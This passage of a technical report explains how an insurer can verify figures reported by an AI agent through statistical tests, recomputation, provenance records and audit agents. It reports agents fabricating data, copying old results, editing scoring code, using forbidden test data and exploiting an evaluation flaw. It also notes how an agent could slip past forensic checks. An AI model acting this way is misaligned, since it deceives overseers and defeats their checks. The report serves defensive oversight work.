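### Too little variation and odd digits

The same reasoning applies to any series of results. Suppose the agent handles ten batches of 2,000 claims and reports rates between 94.1% and 94.3% for all of them. If every claim had an independent 94.2% chance of correct handling, the batch rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.52 percentage points. The chance of all ten rates falling within 0.2 percentage points of each other would be below 1 in 100,000.

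But this assumes the results are independent, which is often false for software. An agent that always fails on the same type of claim will have a nearly constant success rate if that type always makes up 5.8% of the batch. An agent that repeats the same tasks with its randomness turned off may get the same score every time. Before treating stable results as suspicious, the insurer needs to know how the agent produced them.

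Digit tests are used to find patterns in how people make up numbers. In measurements recorded to enough decimal places, the last digit is nearly random, so each digit from 0 to 9 should appear about 10% of the time. People who invent numbers tend to favour some digits over others. In 2,000 claim amounts, each last digit should appear about 200 times, with a standard deviation of 13, so 260 sevens would need an explanation, though it might be a harmless one, such as a repair firm whose prices all end in 7. In a table of 20 numbers, each digit is expected only twice, so the test is nearly useless.

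Benford's law describes how often each first digit appears in many collections of numbers. The share that start with digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. The law works best when values range over several powers of ten, as claim amounts might if they run from €20 to €200,000. It doesn't apply to values in a narrow range, such as adults' heights, or to numbers that someone assigned, such as policy numbers. Limits can also break the pattern. For example, if customers have to pay the first €500 of any loss, the company will receive few claims for less. The law doesn't apply to the ten batch rates above either, because they fall in a narrow range. They all start with 9, which would be almost impossible under Benford's law but is normal for an agent with a success rate in the nineties.

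### When a model makes up the data

Early evidence suggested that data sets invented by AI models would be easy to spot. In 2023 three eye researchers, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare, used GPT-4 with a tool for running code to invent a data set showing that one cornea operation was better than another. The biostatisticians Jack Wilkinson and Zewen Lu examined it at the request of the journal *Nature*. They found that many patients' names didn't match their recorded sex, too many ages ended in 7 or 8, and patients' eyesight before the operation didn't correlate with their eyesight afterwards.

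In a 2025 study, Taloni and colleagues tested whether a model could avoid such mistakes. They had GPT-4o make twelve data sets for fictional eye studies, and 103 of 304 forensic checks (34%) found signs of fabrication. They then wrote instructions for avoiding those signs and had the model make twelve more data sets. This time only 14 of 304 checks (5%) found any, and four of the data sets passed as authentic. Humans wrote the instructions, but an agent that can run code could apply the checks itself and revise the data until the data passed. Today's agents are also far more capable than either of those models.

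An agent can pass these tests without trying to. GRIM and SPRITE test whether any data set could have produced the reported figures, so they can catch people who invent an average without inventing the data behind it. If the insurer's agent generates a file of 2,000 false marks and calculates its report from that file, the report will pass because a data set with those figures exists. The plausibility tests may not help much either. Carlisle's test is meant to detect groups that chance didn't create, but a standard random number generator creates groups that are consistent with chance. An agent can also use one line of code to generate amounts that follow Benford's law.

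Misattributed figures are a larger gap, since they made up about four in five of the unsupported numbers in the sample described earlier. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that consistency checks don't test whether a number came from the run that supposedly produced it. The quantum computing paper that credited its new method with the baseline's fidelity of 0.9992 would pass, because 0.9992 is a possible fidelity. The tests catch misattribution mainly when an agent mixes parts of two results. Suppose last month's rate was 94.2%, from 1,554 correct decisions on 1,650 claims. If an agent reports that rate and count with this month's total of 2,000 claims, the tests would catch the error, because 1,554 out of 2,000 is 77.7%. They would miss it if the agent copied only the percentage, because 94.2% is possible with either total.

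No one seems to have published a count of how often AI-written papers fail GRIM or statcheck. The evaluations discussed earlier relied mainly on agents' files rather than these tests.

These tests are still worth running on every report, because they take little effort and agents make careless errors. They work best if the overseer fixes the format and requires the number of correct cases, the total and unrounded results for every figure. This also avoids the reading problems that limit statcheck. Journals offer some evidence that routine checks help. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compared more than 7,000 articles from two psychology journals that adopted statcheck and two that didn't. Inconsistencies fell considerably more steeply in the journals that adopted it. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, though, and a fall in inconsistencies doesn't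 mean that the research improved. An agent that runs the checks before submitting its report will likewise remove the inconsistencies, including any that would have led the overseer to a deeper problem.

### What a failed test justifies

Carlisle's survey included 934 trials from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and flagged 11 of them. The journal contacted each trial's authors. According to CBS News, Carlisle's analysis was wrong in five cases, and the authors had made terminology errors in five more. Springston's *Researchers Revisit Landmark Nutrition Trial* quotes the editors' explanation that the authors who made those errors had confused standard deviations with standard errors. A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average, and in a group of 100 patients it is ten times smaller than the standard deviation. If a table labels standard errors as standard deviations, ordinary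 differences between groups of that size look ten times too large.

The eleventh case was a well-known trial of the Mediterranean diet with about 7,500 participants. Its researchers checked their records and found that one site had let other members of a household join after the first without randomizing them. They retracted the paper and published a new analysis, which reached the same main conclusion. The journal's editor saw no sign of fraud in any of the cases.

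The test led to six useful corrections in 11 cases, but as far as the journal could tell, treating its flags as proof of fraud would have been wrong every time. The right response to a failed test is to ask for the raw records, which can settle the question. Individual patients' data have revealed false trials that were not apparent from summary tables. Until the records arrive, the insurer has good reason to keep supervising its agent.

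Some test failures justify more suspicion than others. If a figure fails GRIM, and the tester has the sample size and rounding right, the report definitely contains an error, though it may only be a typing error. If the data fail a digit or baseline test, they don't fit the tester's assumptions, which may themselves be wrong. Running many such tests will also produce false alarms by chance. An insurer that runs 20 tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, on each of 500 honest reports should expect about 100 false alarms.

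The insurer should get the records before it tells the agent which figure failed. Otherwise the agent could correct the figure, or change the records to match it, and the next report would pass the test. A hash of the marks, stored when the agent finished the work, would show whether the file had changed since.

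## Recomputing figures from the raw records

An overseer that has the raw records can recalculate a reported figure outside the agent's control. If the insurer counts 1,884 correct marks among 2,000 claims, the reported 94.2% follows from the records. If it counts 1,844, the reported figure is false, even though it would have passed every consistency test.

### From the records to a second figure

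The insurer should start by taking the records from the systems that created them. Its claims database lists every claim, and its payment system shows what it paid. An export that the agent prepared might lack the 40 failures that the agent dropped as "incomplete", so the insurer should pull the list of claims itself and check whether it also has 2,000 entries.

Next, the insurer has to write down exactly what the figure measures. It must specify which claims to include, whether a reopened claim counts twice, and whether a decision to pay counts as correct if the amount was wrong. It should do this before calculating anything, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose the definition that matches the report.

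A loose definition can allow a misleading result even if every number is reproducible. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, describes an agent that had to match pictures with captions. One configuration of the agent's system found the right caption for 79.0% of pictures, but the right picture for only 0.1% of captions. Another found the right picture for 79.26% of captions, but the right caption for only 0.1% of pictures. The agent reported the 79.0% and the 79.26% as results of a single method. Anyone who recomputed the two numbers separately would have confirmed both, so the definition also has to require both scores to come from the same configuration.

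The calculation should then run in a clean environment, such as a new machine or an isolated container that holds only the records, the necessary software and the overseer's own copy of the code. Leftover files can spoil the check. In an early ResearchGym test, an agent failed to generate some data, searched the disk, found folders from five earlier runs and copied results from one of them. A recomputation on the same disk might have used the copied files and appeared to confirm the agent's work. Garikaparthi and colleagues isolated the workspaces for their final runs.

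Finally, the insurer compares the two figures, using a tolerance that it set in advance. For a simple count, the tolerance is zero.

### Rerunning the agent's code or writing new code

The easiest way to recompute a figure is to run the agent's own code again. This shows whether the code and the records produce the reported number, so it can catch a figure that the agent typed in, copied from another run or took from an outdated file. But rerunning the code also repeats any mistake in it.

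In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found such mistakes in two systems that automate machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The systems had to write programs to classify strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule. In some runs, the researchers secretly reversed 30% of the labels in the test data, so even a program that had learnt the rule perfectly would score only 70%. One Agent Laboratory paper reported 71.0%. Its code had used only part of the test data, and a score on a smaller sample can exceed 70% by chance. In another run, the system invented its own data set to save time. Neither paper disclosed the change. Rerunning the code would have repeated both substitutions, but an analyst who wrote a new evaluation from the task description would have loaded the full test set and got a different result.

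A new analysis works best if its author has the definition of the statistic but hasn't seen the agent's code. It can contain mistakes too, and a second AI model may misread an ambiguous definition in the same way as the first. Doing both checks helps to locate a problem:

| Agent's code, run again | New analysis | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 94.2% | 94.2% | The figure follows from the records, although the records may be wrong |
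| 94.2% | 92.4% | The two programs use different claims or definitions, or one has a bug |
| 92.4% | 92.4% | The reported figure came from somewhere else |
| 92.4% | 94.2% | The agent supplied the wrong version of its code |

In the second case, the insurer can compare the two programs' results claim by claim. The difference between 94.2% and 92.4% is 36 claims, few enough for someone to read.

### How close the figures need to be

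Some figures change every time the program runs. Training an AI model, for example, involves random choices, which depend on a starting number called the seed. Even with the same seed, results can vary between machines, because computers round after each addition and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order.

To decide how far a recomputed average may differ from the reported one, the overseer needs to know how much results vary between seeds. If results from different seeds have a standard deviation of s, the difference between an average of m reported runs and an average of k new runs has a standard deviation of s × √(1/m + 1/k). With three runs in each average, that is 0.82s, and a tolerance of about 1.6s would reject an accurately reported figure one time in 20. If those six runs are the only evidence about s, the estimate of s is rough, and the tolerance should be about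 2.3s to keep the same rejection rate.

A fixed percentage tolerance won't work for every task. One published image classification method that ResearchGym uses for comparison has an accuracy of 88.01%, with a standard deviation of 0.31 points. Another, for training agents by trial and error, has an average score of 4,102, with a standard deviation of 244. A tolerance of 1% would be generous for the first and far too strict for the second.

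The tolerance also has to be small compared with the margin by which the agent passed. The insurer's agent passed the 93% threshold by 1.2 percentage points. If its success rate varied by 1.5 points between runs, one matching run would be weak evidence that the true rate was above 93%, and the insurer would have to average several runs.

An agent that tries many seeds and reports the best result will often stay within the tolerance. Comparing several figures can still expose it, because random differences should go in both directions. The probability that ten independent figures would all be higher in the report than in the recomputation by chance is 1 in 1,024.

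Having an agent do the whole task again is a much weaker check than rerunning its finished code. On ResearchGym's image classification task, three attempts by the same GPT-5 agent averaged 30.75% accuracy with a standard deviation of 37 points, although the best reached 80%. A failed second attempt would therefore be almost no evidence of whether the first had succeeded.

### What raw records reveal

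The benefit of raw records is easiest to see in medicine, where John Carlisle, who developed the test of baseline tables, also examined trials as an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports on 526 trials that researchers submitted between February 2017 and March 2020:

| | Trials with individual patients' data | Trials without |
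|---|---|---|
| Trials examined | 153 | 373 |
| Carlisle found false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Carlisle judged the trial fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

"False" here includes honest errors such as incorrect calculations. The fatally flawed trials are those Carlisle thought a journal would have retracted after publication.

The comparison is partly unfair because the journal at first requested patients' data only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019 it routinely asked for them from authors in the countries that submitted the most trials. In Carlisle's counts by country for this later period, 59 of 137 trials with patients' data (43%) contained false data, compared with two of 75 without them. Suspicion about particular trials therefore can't explain most of the gap, though the choice of countries may explain some of it.

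Carlisle recalculated the averages and statistical tests and looked for patterns in the spreadsheets, for example by colouring repeated values and plotting each column in its original order. One 536-row spreadsheet contained several copied blocks, which Carlisle found only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. By then Carlisle had edited the trial through five revisions without noticing anything wrong, and the journal had published it.

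Summary figures would have exposed few of these problems. A journal that requested records only from trials with a p-value below 0.01 on Carlisle's test of baseline tables would have missed 61 of the 73 trials with false data. In *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024) later reviewed 209 trials from the second period. The journal's investigators had patients' data for all 35 of the trials they judged bad enough to retract. This isn't independent confirmation, because it relies on the same investigations, but it shows how much the investigators depended on the records.

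For AI agents, the useful records include logs and code. The audit study mentioned earlier, *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), is the later version of the work on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. It used a language model as the auditor to look for five faults, such as selecting the best result afterwards or replacing the data without saying so. Half of the cases contained the fault in question, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The auditor did barely better than that with the paper alone, at 53.7%, but reached 81.5% with the working files.

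The 81.5% accuracy is probably higher than an overseer could expect in practice. The researchers planted some of the faults themselves and gave the auditor detection rules for each kind. Faults may also be much rarer than one in two. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports are faulty and the auditor is right 81.5% of the time on both faulty and sound reports. The auditor would flag about 41 faulty reports and 176 sound ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

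ResearchGym's inspection procedure has the opposite weakness. Garikaparthi and colleagues report that it often fails to flag cheating, so a run that passes may still involve cheating. After each run, an inspection agent based on GPT-5 reads the logs and the history of file changes, looking for signs such as edited scoring code or suspiciously perfect results. The agent labelled 15 runs suspicious, including four staged tests, and the researchers confirmed cheating in all 15 by manual review. An inspection cost $0.59 and took about seven minutes on average, which makes it a cheap way to choose runs for full recomputation.

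### How many figures to recompute

The insurer should always recompute the 94.2%, because its decision depends on that figure. If the agent's reports contain hundreds of other figures, the insurer can check a random sample of them, chosen after the agent has submitted the reports.

If a share f of the figures is wrong, n randomly chosen figures are all correct with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so recomputing them finds at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding an error, a reviewer needs to recompute 29 figures if 10% are wrong, 59 if 5% are wrong, and 299 if 1% are wrong. The number needed is roughly 3/f.

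If all 59 checks pass, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the figures are wrong, but it can't conclude that all of them are right.

The formula assumes that checking a wrong figure always reveals the error. If checks catch only 80% of wrong figures, f becomes 0.8 × 5%, or 4%, and the number of checks needed rises from 59 to 74. The formula also assumes a large supply of figures. If a report has only 40 figures and two are wrong, 31 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. Errors may also share a cause, as when one faulty program produces 30 figures, so checking a figure from each program is a better use of time than checking many from the same one.

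The formula is less helpful for the marks on individual claims. If 25 of the 1,884 decisions marked correct were actually wrong, the insurer would need to examine more than 200 of the 1,884 for a 95% chance of finding one. Finding one wouldn't show how many others were wrong. To learn that, the insurer has to estimate the error rate from a random sample, which a later section explains.

### Whether checks deter false reports

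Checks may also prevent false reports, if whoever is responsible for them expects to be caught. Suppose a false report brings a gain g if nobody checks it and a penalty F if somebody does. With an audit rate of a, the expected return from cheating is (1 − a)g − aF. This is negative when

a > g/(g + F).

If the penalty is 20 times the gain, the threshold audit rate is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the penalty equals the gain, it is 50%. Audits that catch half of the false reports they examine have to be twice as frequent, which raises the 4.8% threshold to 9.5%.

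Liu and colleagues' mathematical model of AI research and peer review gives an equivalent condition. In the model, authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted, which needn't be dishonest. Suppose work designed for acceptance is worth three units more than exploratory research when reviewers are superficial, and one unit less when they are careful. If all other reviews are superficial, careful audits must cover more than 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of papers to make exploratory research the better choice. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a low audit rate must be combined with a heavy penalty.

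The calculation applies quite well to a company that sells an agent, because a contract can require the company to refund its fees, or let the customer leave, if it delivers false figures. It is harder to apply to the agent itself, which doesn't pay fines and may have no memory of an earlier audit. Telling the agent that the insurer will check 5% of its figures might change its behaviour, as any other instruction might, but it won't necessarily weigh the gain from false figures against the penalty.

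A penalty could have more effect during training. A developer could recompute some of the model's figures and give it a lower reward for false ones. Once the audit rate passed the threshold, honest reports would receive a higher reward on average than false ones. The danger is that training would also reward a model for falsifying only the figures the developer can't recompute.

Rewards can distort an AI agent's reports even if the agent never decides to cheat. Both systems that Luo and colleagues studied use an AI evaluator to choose which experiment to report. The researchers gave each evaluator five candidates, ranked by their results on the data used for development, and then reversed the candidates' scores on the final test. Agent Laboratory's evaluator chose the top-ranked candidate 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% of the time after it. After the reversal, the evaluator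 in The AI Scientist v2 chose the lowest-ranked candidate in nearly half of the cases. Both evaluators could see the final test scores, which researchers are supposed to set aside until the end. Hiding those scores would remove this bias without audits or penalties.

Deterrence also can't prevent unintended errors, and misattribution is often unintended. The prospect of a check may still make people more careful. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that after the journal *Anaesthesia* requested data and code for 68 trials, six trial teams (9%) reported errors in their own manuscripts before anyone had examined their data. There was no comparison group, so some might have found the errors anyway. Agents may respond less well to such a request, given the lenient self-checking that Lee and colleagues found.

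### What gets in the way

Recomputation is often impossible because the necessary material is missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 research systems. Of these, 20 (83%) had public code, but only nine (38%) had public seeds or execution traces (step-by-step records of what the system did), which are needed to reproduce a run. The survey relied on public material and didn't test whether the code still worked, so even fewer systems may be reproducible in practice.

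When the journal *Anaesthesia* asked groups that had run medical trials, by contrast, 59 of the 68 supplied patients' data but only 24 supplied usable code. Missing code is a smaller problem for an overseer than missing records, because it can write a new analysis of the records but cannot recompute anything without them. An insurer can avoid both problems by requiring the records, code, seeds and logs in its contract before the agent starts work.

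Recounting 2,000 marks takes seconds, but running a whole benchmark can be expensive. Garikaparthi and colleagues estimate that theirs costs over $300 in model fees and about $360 in computing. Rerunning finished code avoids most of the model fees but not the computing costs. Logs cost less to examine but can exceed 40 million tokens (words or parts of words), so in practice another AI model has to read them.

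The insurer's hardest problem is that the agent wrote some of the records, including the marks, so a recount can't show whether the marks are right. Carlisle's spreadsheets had the same weakness because their authors could invent the data, and in one case the authors said a medical student had done so. Carlisle detected made-up data that left visible patterns, such as repeated sequences, but an agent's false records may have none.

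Protecting the agent's marks from later changes, which the section on logs covers, doesn't correct marks that were wrong from the start. The insurer can compare some of the agent's entries with records that the agent couldn't write. For example, the payment system may show that the company paid a claim that the agent listed as refused. But no other system recorded whether each decision followed the company's rules, so someone has to check that by reviewing the claim files and judging the decisions again.

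## Tracing each figure to the code and run that produced it

Before the insurer can recompute the 94.2%, it has to know which marks, which program and which run the figure came from. If the agent's folder holds three versions of the marks and two scoring programs, six calculations are possible, and one of them may give 94.2% by coincidence. With a provenance record, which documents how a figure was produced, the insurer doesn't have to guess which calculation the agent used. The record also helps against misattribution, the most common fault among the unsupported numbers in the sample described earlier.

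### What the record must hold

The World Wide Web Consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary for such records. It describes the history of a piece of data with three basic terms. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a number. An activity, such as a program run, takes place over a period of time and uses or generates entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an entity, an activity or another agent. Agents in this sense include people, companies and ordinary software as well as AI agents.

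PROV also defines relations between them. A run uses a data file and generates a result, and the result derives from the data. A run can have a plan, which is an entity that sets out the intended steps. Analysis code fits this description. If the insurer's agent settled its 2,000 claims in November, the record for the 94.2% might look like this:

| PROV term | Content of the record |
|---|---|
| Entity: reported figure | "94.2% of November claims handled correctly", rounded to one decimal from 0.942 |
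| Entities: source data | The insurer's own list of 2,000 claims and the agent's file of marks, with a hash of each |
| Entity: plan | Version 3 of the scoring program, with its hash. It counts each reopened claim once and divides the number of correct marks by the number of claims |
| Activity: run | Run 17 on the insurer's server, with its start time, settings and software versions |
| Entity: result | A file containing 1,884, 2,000 and 0.942 |
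| Agents | The AI agent wrote the marks, an analyst at the insurer wrote the program, and the insurer's server started the run |

The record should include how a figure was rounded, because rounding can change a decision. A rate of 92.6%, rounded to a whole number, would appear to reach the 93% threshold.

An entity has "fixed aspects", so in one of W3C's examples, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two different entities. Likewise, the file of marks before an edit and the file after it are two entities, and the record has to identify the one the run read. A hash does this better than a file name, which usually stays the same after an edit.

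The record needs the formula and its inputs as well as a list of the files the program opened, because a program can open a file without deriving the figure from it. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. The insurer's program might likewise open October's marks only to copy the column headings.

PROV is only a vocabulary, so an agent could write a complete and well-formed record for a figure it invented. The software that runs the calculation should write the record, without relying on the agent's account.

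Penkov and Shen (2026) describe such a system in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*. Their materials laboratory keeps its results in a database where both people and AI agents make entries. Originally, the database didn't link numbers to files. Penkov and Shen traced 26 numbers that people had typed in. Thirteen matched what the laboratory's software extracted from the attached instrument files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. One hardness value was 14.1 gigapascals in the database, but the software now extracted 8.97 from the stored file. The database alone couldn't show whether the file had changed, the software had changed, or someone had selected different measuring points.

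For each number, the redesigned database can store the source file, the version of the program that read it and any selection that the user made. The measured height of one coating ranged from 230 to 770 nanometres, depending on which areas of the surface the user selected for comparison. For some quantities that depend on several files, the server applies a registered formula to values already in the database and doesn't accept a result that the agent calculated. A later check can repeat each extraction and calculation and flag any that give a different answer.

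In two trials, AI agents recorded 46 numbers in this system, and all passed the check. A separate script that didn't use the laboratory's reading software closely reproduced 44 of them and came within about 10% on the other two. The system's developers ran both trials, which were small. Changing a number in the database also overwrites the old value, so recovering it would require a separate log.

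### Working out where a figure came from

Many agents don't keep such records, so the overseer has to work out a figure's source from the files the agents leave behind. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program to do this for the agent-written papers in *Into the Unknown*. It uses fixed rules and no AI model.

The checker first collects the figures in a paper that have at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It records the words around each figure or, if the figure is in a table, its row label, column heading and caption. Then it lists the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, along with their labels and file names. It leaves out the paper's text and the agent's notes and code, because finding a number there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.

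Next, it looks for matching values. A file entry u matches a reported figure v with d decimal places if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ,

which means that u rounds to v. For percentages the checker also tries 100u, so 0.942 matches 94.2%. It discards matches from bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a summary figure rarely comes from there.

The checker then scores how well the words around the figure fit the label of each matching entry. If C is the set of content words near the figure and E is the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

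s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|).

The numerator counts the words in both sets, and |C ∪ E| counts the words in either. Dividing by the square root of |C ∪ E| lowers the score of entries with long, general descriptions, which would overlap with almost anything. The figure receives the score of its best match. Suppose the words next to the insurer's 94.2% are "November claims handled correctly", and a file contains 0.942 under the label "November claims correct rate". The two phrases share two of their six different words, so the score is 2/(√6 × √4), or 0.41.

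A wrong number can also score well by chance if the files contain many similar results. The checker therefore repeats the process with ten decoy values, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units of the last decimal place above and below the reported figure. For 94.2%, the decoys run from 93.2% to 95.2% in steps of 0.2, leaving out 94.2% itself. If n decoys score at least as high as the reported figure, the checker calculates p = (1 + n)/11. The strict version requires p to be at most 0.1, so the figure has to beat all ten decoys.

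There are three possible verdicts:

- **Certified:** the figure scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.
- **Unattributed:** the value is in the files, but it fails one or both of those tests.
- **Untraced:** no entry matches the value, apart from any in bulk data.

One paper in the study reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two file entries matched, and the better match was 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the checker certified the figure. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for a method of encoding sensor data. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker left the figure unattributed. The human annotator agreed in both cases.

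### How well the checker works

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared several methods with their hand-made labels for the 211 reported results described earlier:

| Method | Accepted traceable figures | Accepted unsupported figures |
|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere in the files | 100% | 94% |
| Context score alone | 60% | 15% |
| Strict checker | 49% | 13% |
| AI verifier | 95% | 36% |

Checking a figure by searching for its value is almost useless, because the search accepted 87% of the unsupported figures in one sample and 95% in the other. Of the 85 figures the strict checker certified, 78 (92%) were traceable, but after weighting, it found only about a third of the traceable figures.

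On these labels, the decoy test seems to make things worse, because it rejects many traceable figures and hardly improves accuracy. But it helps catch the deliberately altered figures mentioned earlier. The context score alone accepted 18.9% of them, while the full checker accepted 1.3%. The decoy test is therefore most useful if an agent might invent numbers.

Similar labels can still cause a false match. The insurer's files might contain 0.942 only under "October claims correct rate", while the report labels it "November claims handled correctly". The two labels share only one of their seven distinct words, but the score is 0.19, which is above the threshold. If no decoy matches anything in the files, the checker would certify October's rate as November's.

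The AI verifier, Claude Opus 5.5, received the annotators' instructions, the text around each figure and the three best-matching file entries. It recognised nearly all the traceable figures but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. The two methods work better together. Among 129 figures that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When the AI verifier accepted a figure that the checker hadn't certified, it was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough for deciding what a person should look at first, but not for accepting a figure that the overseer's decision depends on.

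An uncertified figure may still be correct. In the sample held back for final testing, the annotator found a source for 19 of the 31 results that the checker hadn't certified, so an insurer that treated every uncertified figure as an error would be wrong more often than not. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 results in their other sample that had a source but weren't certified. For 13, the checker had found the right entry, but its score was slightly too low, typically because one sentence reported several numbers. For six, nearby results had similar labels, so the decoys scored just as well. For the other 18, a different entry scored highest.

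Developers could prevent many of these problems by having agents label each result descriptively and insert figures into reports directly from the result files. Even then, certification would show only that a recorded result supports the figure. If the agent wrote 0.942 into a well-labelled file without calculating anything, the checker would accept it.

### The right number for the wrong thing

An agent can also copy a figure from a reliable document but misreport what it measures. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 540 questions about US company filings. One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. That number was in a filing, but it was the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

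NumTrace applies three checks to each figure. The value check compares its digits with the cited source and repeats any arithmetic. The binding check tests whether the figure refers to the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope. The support check tests whether the source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning. When a figure passes the value check but fails the binding check, Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error.

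| Agent | Passed value check | Passed binding check | Right number, wrong account | Share of all failing figures with this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 68% |

The agents rarely miscopied a number. They had the most trouble with questions about the combined holdings of an investment group, where fewer than half of each agent's figures passed the binding check. For a single firm's holding on the same form, at least 87.8% passed. The group results are rough because the benchmark had only nine usable groups.

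Despite its name, the category includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. Without those cases, it still accounts for 54% to 72% of failing figures, depending on the agent. The agents could read only the passages that a search program retrieved, so some may never have seen the figures they needed. DeepSeek's model declined to answer far less often than the other two, so the pass rates are a poor basis for ranking the three.

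These results suggest that a provenance record should state what a figure refers to as well as where it came from. The insurer's 94.2% could be the rate for motor claims only, which would be an error of scope. It could also be the share of the money paid out correctly, which might differ greatly from the share of claims if the agent made its mistakes on the largest claims.

### Using another agent to search the records

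A long project can leave far more logs and code than a person could read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its state after every action. Separate AI agents, called audit agents, can search these saved states, trace a statement to its evidence and rerun analyses.

The researchers tested the audit agents on 50 statements from the system's work on classifying stars, 25 of which they had falsified to make the results look better. An auditor that used GPT-5.6 Sol searched for the false statements and achieved an average F1 score of 0.965. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of false statements found, and a perfect score is 1. The same model scored 0.268 when it had the report but no records. Flagging all 50 statements would have scored 0.67, so without the records the auditor must have missed most of the false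 ones.

How the records were organised also mattered. Auditors did worse on the records of two other research systems. In one test, the researchers raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The summary they needed only pointed to the file that contained the true figure.

The researchers also asked eight people to find planted errors in a paper within an hour. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the saved states and an audit agent:

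| | Paper and code only | With saved states and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person, on average | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny. The test also can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the saved states. Findings that didn't match a planted error may still have been correct, since the paper may have contained real errors too.

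An audit agent found one serious error that nobody had planted. While developing a model of protein mutations, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data against its instructions. The audit agent traced some stored predictions to the download and identified the round of work in which it happened. The researchers returned to the state saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and continued. This shows that an auditor can find unplanted errors, but one case can't show how many it misses.

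### Who controls the analysis code

A figure can depend heavily on the program that calculates it. Zhu and colleagues found 18 kinds of fault in an early version of NumTrace's scoring program. After they fixed these faults, the share of Claude's figures that passed the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers hadn't changed. The insurer therefore needs to know who wrote its scoring program, who could change it, and which version ran.

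The insurer's program only has to count marks and divide, so an analyst can write it in a few lines. For a more complicated statistic, the agent might write the first version. Someone who understands the calculation should then review it, and the agent should no longer be able to change it. The reviewer should test the program on inputs with known answers. For example, if 60 of 100 marks are correct, it should return 60%. It should also handle missing marks and duplicate claims as the definition requires.

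The approved program should run outside the agent's workspace, under an account that the agent can't use. The agent can put its file of marks in a submission folder. The insurer's system then copies the file, takes the list of claims from its own database and runs the calculation. It writes the result where the agent can read it but not change it. If the scoring program needs repair, the agent can propose a change, but a person has to approve the new version. The system should then recalculate any earlier results that the fault might have affected.

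Pinning the program's hash ensures that only the approved version runs. The insurer calculates the hash when it approves the program and stores the hash where the agent can't access it. Before each run, a launcher calculates the hash again and stops if the two differ. If they match, it runs the program and saves the hash with the result. Software libraries, settings and reference data can also change the result, so the insurer has to pin them too. SHA-256 is a better choice than the older MD5, because people can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

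NumTrace uses several of these precautions. A SHA-256 hash identifies its collection of 2,163 documents, and the software checks the hash when it loads them. Agents choose the formulas, but the benchmark's software evaluates them. After freezing the scoring program, Zhu and colleagues reran it and reproduced all 36 saved output files exactly.

Pinning works only if the agent can't change the launcher or the stored hash. An overseer that doesn't control the machine needs stronger evidence, such as attested execution, in which hardware or a trusted service signs a statement of what ran. Pinning also doesn't detect faults that were already in the program when it was approved.

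### When the agent's output can affect the test

Separation is harder when the agent's output is a program, because the test has to run it. In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes small programs called kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard software.

Outsiders couldn't reproduce the speeds. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code used memory. In a number of cases, the flaw let kernels avoid the correctness check.

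This could happen without any intention to cheat. The system combined a language model with evolutionary optimisation, which produces many variants and builds on the highest-scoring ones, including any that score well by avoiding a check. Pinning the evaluation code wouldn't have helped, because the flaw was in the code that Sakana AI meant to run.

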